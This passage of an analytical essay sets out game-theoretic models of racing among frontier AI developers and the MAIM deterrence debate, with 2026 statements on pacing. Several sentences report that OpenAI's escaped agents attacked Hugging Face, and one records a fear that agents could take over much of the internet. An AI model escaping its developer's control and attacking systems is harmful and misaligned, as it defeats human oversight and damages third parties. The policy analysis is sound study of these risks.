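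Baliga and Sjöström treat each side as a single decision-maker, although they acknowledge that real countries contain factions. Companies contain them too. A developer's safety staff might sincerely promise a longer test, and the sales staff might later persuade the chief executive to shorten it. However, Baliga and Sjöström also find that fear cannot spread if both sides know for certain what one of them wants. A single developer that could prove it prefers caution might therefore stop the spiral of fear by itself, which is one reason for the interest in embedded evaluators.

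Cheap talk may also inform rivals because a state that comes to see another as hostile can do more than back down or fight. It can arm, look for allies or strike first, as Trager (2010) pointed out in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*. In his model of crisis bargaining, where threatened states have these options, even cheap talk by an adversary can change beliefs about its intentions.

### What players do in the laboratory

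Experimenters have tested Aumann's objection with people playing for money. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper and three colleagues used a game with a safe choice that paid 800 points whatever the other player did. The risky choice paid 1,000 points if both players took it and nothing otherwise, so it was the better bet only for a player who was more than 80% sure the other would take it too. Without messages, pairs almost never both took the risk. When one player could make a nonbinding announcement of a choice beforehand, about half of pairs did, and when both players could, about nine in ten did.

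But in that game, a player who chose safety gained nothing by misleading the other, since safety paid 800 either way. Gary Charness's *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000) used payoffs like those in Aumann's argument, where a player who takes the safe choice earns more if the other takes the risk. Messages still helped players cooperate when the sender announced a choice before making it, but they helped much less when the sender had already chosen. People apparently believed a stated intention more readily than a claim about a decision already made.

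These results suggest that nonbinding promises can have some value. They are weaker evidence about AI companies, because the players knew the payoffs and knew that mutual cooperation was best for both. Frontier developers do not know each other's payoffs, and far more money is at stake. Prisoner's dilemma experiments cited by Jervis also suggest that players cooperate more when the rewards for cooperation are higher or the gains from exploiting the other player are lower.

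### From theory to AI companies

Askell and colleagues conclude that a company can make its rivals more cautious by giving them information about its own intentions and actions. They also conclude that when one company visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it more in return, and that distrust tends to spread in the same way. Askell and colleagues therefore warn against needlessly hostile talk about AI development, and note that some readiness to forgive can keep one misread action from starting a cycle of growing distrust.

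They suggest that developers explain how they decide whether to release a model, admit visitors to their laboratories, and do joint research, which would also show each company what the others are working on. They prefer a gradual increase in openness, so that each company can reveal a little, see whether its rivals respond in kind, and stop if they do not. This is close to Jervis's advice to divide a large exchange into small ones.

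The analysis by Askell and colleagues makes companies' conduct seem easier to interpret than it is. It sorts conduct into cooperation and defection, but a company can spend any amount on safety and may unintentionally spend too little. Its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept its word. The researchers acknowledge these problems, and they also expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, because companies then gain more by cutting corners. Several frontier developers have been close together in 2026, so the payoffs may favor cooperation least when assurances are most needed.

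Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held to adapt Cold War methods to AI. Confidence-building measures are agreed exchanges of information, notice or access that reduce misunderstanding between rivals. The participants proposed six kinds:

- hotlines for use in a crisis
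- sharing reports of incidents
- "system cards", which document what a model can do, its limits and the results of its tests
- marking AI-generated content so that people can trace its origin
- joint exercises, including attempts to make models misbehave
- sharing datasets and tests

Shoker and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent conflict between states, but they expected AI companies to carry out some of the measures themselves. Such measures are usually voluntary and easy to change, and rivals who would refuse a treaty may accept them. Shoker and colleagues also saw an advantage specific to AI, which is that competitors can share safety research and keep performance research to themselves because the two are largely separate.

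That separation makes exchange easier, but it also limits how much the exchange can reassure rivals. Most of the six measures convey safety information. Only a hotline is designed to let one side ask another what it intends, and it works only if the other side answers. Shoker and colleagues recall that in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the American defense secretary. Outsiders often cannot check system cards, and a rival may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its model can do. The participants also did not settle what counts as an incident or why a company would report its own.

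### Support among developers in 2026

By the summer of 2026, many people inside AI companies were saying that they would slow down if others did. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), their best-known statement, appeared on July 28 with more than 1,200 signatures from AI company employees and later had 1,386. The signers warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, so that the option would exist, but they did not ask for a pause.

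Fortune (2026) called it unusual to see such fierce competitors on one list. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helps create "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. This matters in an assurance game, where a developer may doubt its rival only because it thinks the rival doubts it. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

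Other signers were less hopeful. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several, including Danny Sawyer of Google, who considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no company was willing to stop alone. The statement is good evidence that many employees would welcome joint restraint, but most of them do not set release dates, and they asked for tools and government help as well as dialogue. Axios called the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma in the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If that is strictly true, knowing that rivals share the worry will not be enough to slow the race.

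Amodei's first essay on pacing followed on September 12. In 2023 he had seen little sense in slowing down, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He was telling his rivals that the outcome in the bottom right-hand corner of the payoff table was worse than they thought.

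He also addressed their fear of being left behind. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. The Indian Express quotes him later urging companies to set standards together voluntarily, since laws take time. But he thought American companies should not slow down if Chinese developers remained free to advance.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, and promised to admit embedded evaluators as Anthropic had. The next day he added that companies didn't need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development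 slow down?*. OpenAI had also paused the training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. OpenAI gave up more by delaying training than by posting on social media. But it did so after its own agents had misbehaved, so the delays are weak evidence of what it would do if a rival were racing.

Hassabis said Amodei's essay pointed in the right direction but its details needed work, and he linked it to his own proposal for a standards body. Musk's endorsement was three words, and International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic is a major customer for his data centers. Musk had made a more substantial suggestion in July, which Sharma (2026) recounts in *From AI race to AI brakes*. He wanted developers to give rivals early access to their models so that the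 rivals could look for security risks before release. Each company would then see how careful the others were, but also how capable their next models were, which might tempt it to hurry.

ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wanted each company to take responsibility for its own products. His refusal shows that a frontier developer could decline to endorse the idea, which makes the others' agreement slightly more informative. Those who agreed may still have been insincere, because in Baliga and Sjöström's model the most determined racers also present themselves as doves.

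Zuckerberg's position also makes caution harder to justify for the companies that did agree. Suppose a developer has the payoffs in the first table but faces three rivals, any one of which could undo the benefit of its caution by racing. To hold back, it needs to be more than 2/3 sure that all three will do the same. If it judges each rival separately, it must be about 87% sure of every one, and strong assurances from two cannot make up for serious doubt about the third.

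## The case that knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous

Talks meant to calm a race between AI developers could make it worse, because developers can hardly discuss how they would respond to one another without revealing something about their progress. If one company learns that a competitor is just behind, it may shorten its safety tests to stay ahead, and the competitor may shorten its own to overtake.

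Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) gave the best-known version of this argument in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016. Later researchers found that the report's conclusion depends heavily on whether a small lead is enough to win.

### A race that the leader always wins

Each developer in the model has a capability *x*, which it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *x* − *s*. The developer with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

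A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. It doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two developers know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance its AI will work. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore stays behind as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result.

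Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a developer's score, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of the most that anyone could gain by cutting corners. With that lead, the outcome depends on enmity as follows:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff if the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |

In each row, the follower would gain nothing by overtaking. If the leader in the middle row chose a safety level of 0.5, it would lose, because the follower could overtake with a level just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by letting the leader win.

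The formula also implies that two developers who know they are exactly level will take no precautions, even if their enmity is very mild. Each can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so both keep cutting precautions until none are left.

### Three levels of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each developer's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in capability usually matter more than differences in care. The researchers then compare three situations to see how information affects the danger.

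In the no-information case, developers don't even know their own capabilities, so both choose the same level of safety, *s*. If one developer lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*, so the expected gain is ε*es*/µ. But the developer would have won half the time anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous in those cases, so the expected loss is ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* is µ/(2*e*).

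With private information, each developer knows only its own capability, *x*, and chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), capped at 1. Weak developers take the biggest risks because they will probably lose if they are careful. With public information, everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, as before.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two developers:

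| Enmity | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but companies can't arrange it because each developer knows its own capabilities. A decision about sharing therefore depends on comparing private with public information. Public information is more dangerous in most of the table, but when enmity is 0.5, it is safer at a µ of 1 and becomes more dangerous when µ passes about 1.7. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging developers to share when both enmity and µ are low, and to keep their knowledge private when either is high. They add that secrecy may make it harder to build trust.

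These averages combine two opposite reactions to learning a rival's capability. A developer with a capability of 1.5, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2 chooses safety of 0.75 if it knows nothing about its rival. If it learns that the rival's capability is 1.4, it cuts its safety to 0.1, which makes disaster nearly certain. If it learns instead that the rival's capability is only 0.4, it chooses complete safety.

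Disclosure tends to do more harm as µ grows because close races remain fairly common. With private information, the danger comes from weak winners. A weak developer can win only if its rival is also weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/µ². Public information makes a race dangerous when rivals are close at any level of ability, and the chance of that falls only as 1/µ.

There are more than two frontier developers, and disclosure can have less effect on risk as their number grows. With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, increasing the number of developers from two to five raises the risk from 42% to 67% under public information and from 33% to 67% under private information. Disclosure makes almost no difference with five developers because they are already taking large risks without it.

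### When a small lead settles little

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this model but drops the assumption that the highest score always wins, because research involves luck and a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. The paper is about states developing military technology, including AI, but the mathematics applies equally to companies.

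If a developer's score is ahead by *k*, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 0, both developers are equally likely to win. A developer with a lead of 0.2 wins 60% of the time if *m* is 2, 77% if it is 6, and 98% if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the one from 2013, in which even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses the same kind of formula to model countries deciding whether to halt work on superintelligence. In that model, the smallest lead guarantees victory only when technological uncertainty disappears.

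This change matters most for developers who are close together. When two of them are exactly level and know it, the equations give each a safety of 2/(*me*), or 1 if that is smaller. With an enmity of 0.9, both are completely careful until *m* reaches about 2.2. Their safety then falls to 0.37 when *m* is 6 and to 0.11 when it is 20, whereas in the 2013 model it would be zero.

Developers are more careful in a less decisive race because giving up safety gains them less. If *m*, which measures how decisive the race is, equals 2, a developer that gives up 0.1 of its safety raises its chance of winning from 50% to 55%, which is hardly worth the extra risk of disaster. If *m* is 20, the same sacrifice raises its chance to 88%.

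Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that revealing capabilities leads rivals to compete less if they are far apart but to cut corners if they are close. In their main example (µ = 1.44, enmity = 0.9), private information is more dangerous until *m* reaches about 6, and public information is more dangerous above that. As a race becomes less decisive, close rivals quickly become more careful, while weak developers who don't know where they stand change their behavior much more slowly.

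Even above that threshold, disclosure may not add much danger. If the highest score always wins, and µ and enmity are the same as before, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% under both private and public information. The 2013 warning therefore holds only when the race is decisive and there is the right combination of enmity and differences in ability.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, which privately believed it was far behind, built its own as fast as it could. Accurate information might have calmed the United States. But when the Soviets launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the Americans learned that they were slightly behind and hurried to catch up. These cases are clearer evidence that states sped up than that they took less care, and they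 do not test the model because they were chosen to illustrate it.

In the 2013 model, it is also the case that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too. This makes weak developers somewhat more careful, since their choices now matter even if they lose. But each developer also gets less of the benefit of its own care, which makes it less careful, and this second effect is stronger. If both sides' precautions count equally, evenly matched rivals with an enmity of 0.9 and an *m* of 6 lower their safety from 0.37 to 0.20.

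This version fits AI better. OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI had not won the race. A developer in third place could have a similar accident, so improving the leader's behavior would not be enough to prevent one.

### Giving up or gambling

A developer that learns it is far behind might leave the race. In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019) studied this possibility in innovation contests such as the Netflix Prize, which rewarded improvements to one of the company's algorithms. In their model, two contestants must reach a milestone and then finish the project. Effort costs money, progress depends partly on luck, and at first nobody knows whether the milestone is achievable.

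Suppose that effort costs 1 a year, that a contestant working steadily needs six months on average to reach the milestone and another year to finish, and that waiting for the prize doesn't reduce its value. A contestant that has passed the milestone will continue if the prize is worth at least 1. A follower that learns its rival has passed the milestone will continue only if the prize is worth at least 2. Bimpikis and colleagues call this discouragement the competition effect.

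The same news also shows that the milestone can be reached, and this encouragement effect can make a follower try harder. Contestants who see nobody making progress lose hope sooner than those who know only about their own failures. Bimpikis and colleagues compared full disclosure with silence about partial progress, holding the expected cost of the prizes equal and making the final prize large enough to keep followers in the contest. With full disclosure, contestants were less likely to finish the project, but they took less time when they did.

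Both effects could operate among AI developers. When OpenAI published its record of falling perplexity, it may have convinced distant competitors that they could not catch up, or closer ones that they could still gain a lot from the same methods. Frontier developers seem less likely to quit than contestants for a prize, because they expect enormous rewards and can sell what they build along the way. The contest model also does not directly represent how careful developers are, since its contestants choose only how hard to work.

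A follower that stays in the race may take more risks than a developer that is level with its rival. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modeled states that can deploy a risky technology immediately or wait until they have learned to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the follower is fairly close, the follower deploys the risky technology to try to get ahead, and the danger falls if it draws level.

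That differs sharply from the 2013 model, in which a level race is always the most dangerous, partly because developers can wait. A developer that has caught up may have a good chance of winning later with a safer product, but one that is slightly behind may think it can only win now. Some laboratory evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when behind and less often when ahead. The size of the gap also affects whether a leader can get a follower to show restraint in exchange for shared technology, as *The IAEA Solution* proposes.

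Stafford and colleagues also argue that sharing safety information can backfire. If competitors are avoiding the riskiest version of a technology, making it safer may lead them to use it, and the greater use can cancel the benefit or even increase the danger. This problem would matter more if a developer were holding back a dangerous model and a rival supplied a partial safeguard that made release seem acceptable. It matters little when developers share fixes for models already on sale, as members of the Frontier Model Forum do.

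### When rivals can respond

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, each developer chooses its precautions once and cannot react to what its rivals do. Real companies can speed up when a rival tries to pull ahead, and a rival that expects this may not try.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modeled two profit-seeking companies that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a flat-out race. Safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk grows as the gap widens. If the danger is low enough, the companies will only race. If it is high enough, flat-out racing is no longer stable, and they can keep to a pace that safety research can match. At levels of danger in between, either outcome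 is possible.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that new capabilities remain hidden, and earn no profits, until the company deploys them. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a company can build before its rival notices and responds, so breaking away becomes more attractive and restraint becomes harder to maintain. In this case, secrecy about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result in *Racing to Ruin*, where a company that stops development can never restart. If each company learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, both continue longer and the risk of ruin rises.

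The same figures can therefore have different effects at different times. If two developers are racing and neither intends to slow down, learning that they are close may lead both to take less care. But if they have begun to hold back, regular measurements of their capabilities would let each check that the other had not secretly resumed at full speed. A single announcement of a breakthrough is little help with this, because it comes after one developer has pulled ahead.

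### How close AI developers are, and what a lead is worth

Applying these models to AI requires knowing Δ, which is the lead divided by the most a developer could gain by dropping its precautions. A gap in test scores does not provide this ratio. If skipping all safety work would bring a release forward by six months, a developer that is one month ahead has a Δ of about 0.17. In the 2013 model, with an enmity of 0.5, that developer could maintain a safety level of only 0.33, and it would need a three-month lead to be completely careful.

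The leading developers have been close together in 2026, but the perplexity curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published late in the year do not show how close. Outsiders can use the curves to judge how fast each company has improved, but not to judge reliably which is ahead, partly because the curves cover only the first stage of training. Comparing products is not enough either, since developers often have private capabilities that they have not deployed, as Fudenberg and Koh point out. Frontier developers' progress is therefore neither fully private nor fully public, and each knows roughly what its rivals are selling but much less about what those rivals have in the laboratory.

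Faster progress does not necessarily make a lead safer. The sharp acceleration that Cotra and colleagues reported for early 2026 means that a month's lead and a month saved on testing are both now worth more capability, so Δ remains the same if all the leading developers have sped up equally.

Another reason to doubt that a small lead decides the race is that Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed training and were still among the leaders in November 2026. If a few weeks had been decisive, these delays would have been commercially reckless. They are weak evidence about the future, though, because the companies may have chosen times when a delay would do them little harm.

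Developers also earn money before anyone wins the race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) compares a large final prize with smaller rewards at each step. In one example, the final prize is worth 10,000 and each step up to 4. If the race takes 100 steps, the final prize is worth 100 a step, and unsafe developers prevail unless their own risk of a setback is high. If it takes a million steps, the final prize is worth only 0.01 a step, and careful developers generally do better. Companies that sell each generation of models to millions of customers look more like competitors in the long race. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of moving first can push companies to deploy too early, but that some may instead wait and learn from a rival's deployment.

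On the other hand, a small lead might become decisive if AI takes over AI research, which the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* warned could happen soon. A developer that automated this research a few months before its competitors could use those months to improve its systems faster than they could. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive in their later stages, as researchers learn which methods work. In their example of the atomic bomb, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, but by 1942 American officials could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. Disclosing capabilities could therefore be helpful early in a race but harmful near its end.

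Developers act on how decisive they believe winning would be, whether or not they are right. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that exaggerated claims of rapid and certain progress can encourage developers to cut corners. Their example, the excitement over large language models in the early 2020s, has turned out to be a poor one because progress has been much faster than the experts they cited expected. The warning still applies to claims that whoever finishes first will win everything. A chief executive who believes this will react to a competitor's good results much as developers do in the 2013 model, even if the company that finishes second would do well.

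In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager noted that leading AI companies regularly published their results and still invested heavily in safety, contrary to the 2013 prediction. That is evidence against the extreme version of the prediction, in which evenly matched rivals take no precautions. But the companies might have invested even more in safety if they had known less about one another, so disclosure may still have done harm. The three researchers also advised against relying too much on any single model, including their own.

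Enmity varies between pairs of developers too. Amodei was unwilling to slow down while Chinese developers remained free to advance, which suggests that he considers a Chinese victory worse than an American one. If other American developers share that view, they are more likely to hurry when they learn that a Chinese company has nearly caught up than when they learn that an American one has.

### What capability models cannot show about intentions

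The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues are about uncertainty over capabilities. They assume that each developer knows how much its rival wants to win and correctly predicts how that rival will behave at any given level of capability. No developer in these models can wrongly suspect a cautious rival of being reckless, so the models cannot be used to test the main claim of those who favor dialogue, which is that correcting this mistake would reduce racing.

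The model can partly account for intentions through enmity. Suppose two developers with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 2 start with private information and face a 19% risk of disaster. If they reveal only their capabilities, the risk rises to 23%. If sharing information also persuades each that the other would use a victory responsibly, and enmity falls to 0.3, the risk is 14%. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging projects to reduce enmity, but they do not work out what happens when an exchange reduces enmity and reveals capabilities at the same time.

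*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that may gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI, and that alone knows whether it would use the advantage to violate another state's sovereignty. The other state must judge what its rival would do after winning, which it cannot learn by measuring the rival's capabilities. A company deciding whether to finish its safety tests also needs to know what its rival will do during the race.

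News of a rival's capabilities can also make it harder to rely on that rival's promise. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer was cautious if it was more than 67% sure that its rival would be. If a conversation reveals that the rival is so close that the developer's payoff from racing alone rises from 3 to 3.5, the developer needs to be more than 80% sure. If the same conversation also raised its confidence from 70% to 75%, it would trust the rival more but switch from caution to racing.

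## The case for deterrence instead of reassurance

Reassurance cannot slow a race if a developer would gain by racing even against a rival it fully trusted. Advocates of deterrence therefore try to make developers worse off if they race.

The best-known proposal of this kind concerns states. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Superintelligence here means AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task. They expected great powers to try to stop a rival from building it, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and bring disaster on everyone. Other states would threaten to disable the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected this would not try.

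### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts beforehand. They add that MAIM's threat can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

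Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. It seems to be both, since Hendrycks and Khoja predict that states will be tempted to sabotage one another's projects in any case, and recommend warnings, graduated responses and inspections to make the temptation less dangerous.

Deterring a state from bidding for superintelligence takes either very reliable sabotage or a penalty much larger than the loss of the project. Suppose the state's rival is holding back. Holding back too is worth 4 to the state, and a successful bid is worth 5. If the rival disables the bid, the state is back where it started but has wasted some money, which leaves it with 3.5. The bid is then worth trying unless the rival is more than 2/3 likely to stop it. If a failed bid instead leaves the state with 0, perhaps because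 a wider conflict follows, even a 20% chance of failure makes the bid no better than holding back. However, the larger penalties are also the ones most likely to start a war.

### Whether the threat would work

In *Refining MAIM*, an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis describes deterrence as a clearly communicated red line backed by a credible commitment to punish anyone who crosses it. He concludes that MAIM, as proposed, does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Most critics focus on three assumptions: that a state can detect a rival's bid in advance, that the rival will believe the threat, and that the victim of sabotage will not escalate.

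In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could detect a bid in advance. He argues that the easiest things to observe, such as chips and data centers, may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with a model that owed much to better algorithms. Anthropic's later disclosure that outsiders had overestimated the computation behind its models supports Arnold's point. Wildeford and Delaney add that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch, and that a state can advance in steps that each seem too small to justify a confrontation.

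Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development needs enormous data centers, which are hard to hide, and that most companies' security is too weak to keep out a capable state. They also name a red line, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to react, although Abecassis thinks it might take only days or weeks. They don't think the line has to be exact. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the power grid.

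The power grid is a weak comparison because everyone would notice if it failed, but automated research is arriving gradually. For example, the share of Anthropic's AI research done by AI could rise for a long time without an obvious point when a rival government should act.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organization RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat would work. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would have reliable enough intelligence to justify starting a war. They also argue that a state that gives up its program under threat loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys, so it may as well continue. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates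 these objections. Wildeford and Delaney think governments may not believe that AI will decide who dominates the world. Governments currently regard training a model as ordinary business and a missile strike on a data center as an outrage.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that threats can be useful even against a state determined to continue. It would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it continued despite repeated warnings, its rivals would learn that its intentions were hostile. But a frightened state might also continue, taking the warnings as proof that its rivals meant to attack. Because of this security dilemma, threats are a poor way to tell a greedy state from a frightened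 one.

The victim might also respond with more than sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that an American nuclear policy review in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China's leaders preferred the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, the United States would have deterred them from sabotage. Rehman and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side examining the other's progress with near paranoia.

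Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race for superintelligence, and that without agreed warnings and graduated responses, states would attack earlier and with less information. They are right that rejecting MAIM would not remove the temptation to attack, but they have not shown that announcing the doctrine would make an attack less likely. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that milder forms of sabotage may stop working as companies protect their projects better, leaving only the most dangerous forms. They could not determine whether deterrence or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

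### Deterrence and reassurance compared

| | Deterrence between states | Reassurance between companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Governments and their intelligence services | Executives and safety staff |
| What each side must know | Whether a rival is making a bid, and what the rival would treat as one | Whether a rival will hold back if it does |
| What happens after a misreading | Needless sabotage and perhaps war, or a bid that nobody stops | Needless racing, or a careful company that loses business |
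| What keeps it going | Each side's projects stay vulnerable and its threats stay believable | Each side keeps gaining more from joint caution than from breaking away |

Misjudging a rival's intentions can do more harm to states than to companies. A developer that wrongly suspects its rival of recklessness may shorten its safety tests, but it can lengthen them again for its next model if it learns of its mistake. A government that attacks because of a wrong suspicion cannot undo the attack. Arnold imagines American officials discovering that China is stockpiling advanced chips and mistaking this for a bid for superintelligence, when China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Wrongly trusting a rival could be just as serious for a state. If superintelligence would bring the power that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect, a state that made this mistake could lose its independence,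 whereas a company would lose customers.

Deterrence can restrain even a state that would gain by racing alone, which reassurance cannot do. But it probably would not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and hardware to eventually make huge data centers unnecessary, leaving states with fewer conspicuous projects to watch or threaten. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can build something easier to verify.

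Mazarr would rather have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that neither would trust the promise much, so he also calls for better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and above all resilience, which includes dispersing and protecting AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, recommend a more resilient AI industry in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. This reasoning resembles Jervis's point about states that can survive being cheated.

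States cannot fully pursue both MAIM and resilience. Mazarr wants states to protect their data centers so that attacking them is less tempting. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see this protection as a drastic escalation, because a well-protected state is freer to make a bid for dominance. Mazarr favors resilience because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single step giving one country control over the others. The acceleration researchers measured in 2026 makes it riskier to rely on that expectation, although progress can be both fast and gradual.

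### Disclosure under threat

States that rely on deterrence need information about one another as much as companies that rely on reassurance do, but they get much of it by spying. Arnold warns that spies who can watch a laboratory can also steal its methods, so monitoring may speed up the race it is supposed to restrain. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to hide its progress and spread false reports that it is behind.

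Mistaken attacks weaken deterrence as well as causing harm. In the earlier example, where a failed bid leaves a state with 0, a chance of failure above 20% is enough to deter it. Suppose the state also expects a 25% chance of being attacked by mistake if it holds back. Holding back is now worth only 3, so the chance of failure must exceed 40% to deter the state. Evidence that a state is holding back therefore makes the threat of attack a stronger deterrent, because it reduces the risk that a state will be attacked despite its restraint.

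Voluntary disclosure would do most to make deterrence stable when a state is holding back its AI development and can prove it, such as by admitting inspectors to its data centers. It would also help if each state explained beforehand which activities would provoke it. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to keep discussing those activities. They also see deterrence as a way to get governments to accept inspections, since governments are unlikely to build an inspection system without a strong reason.

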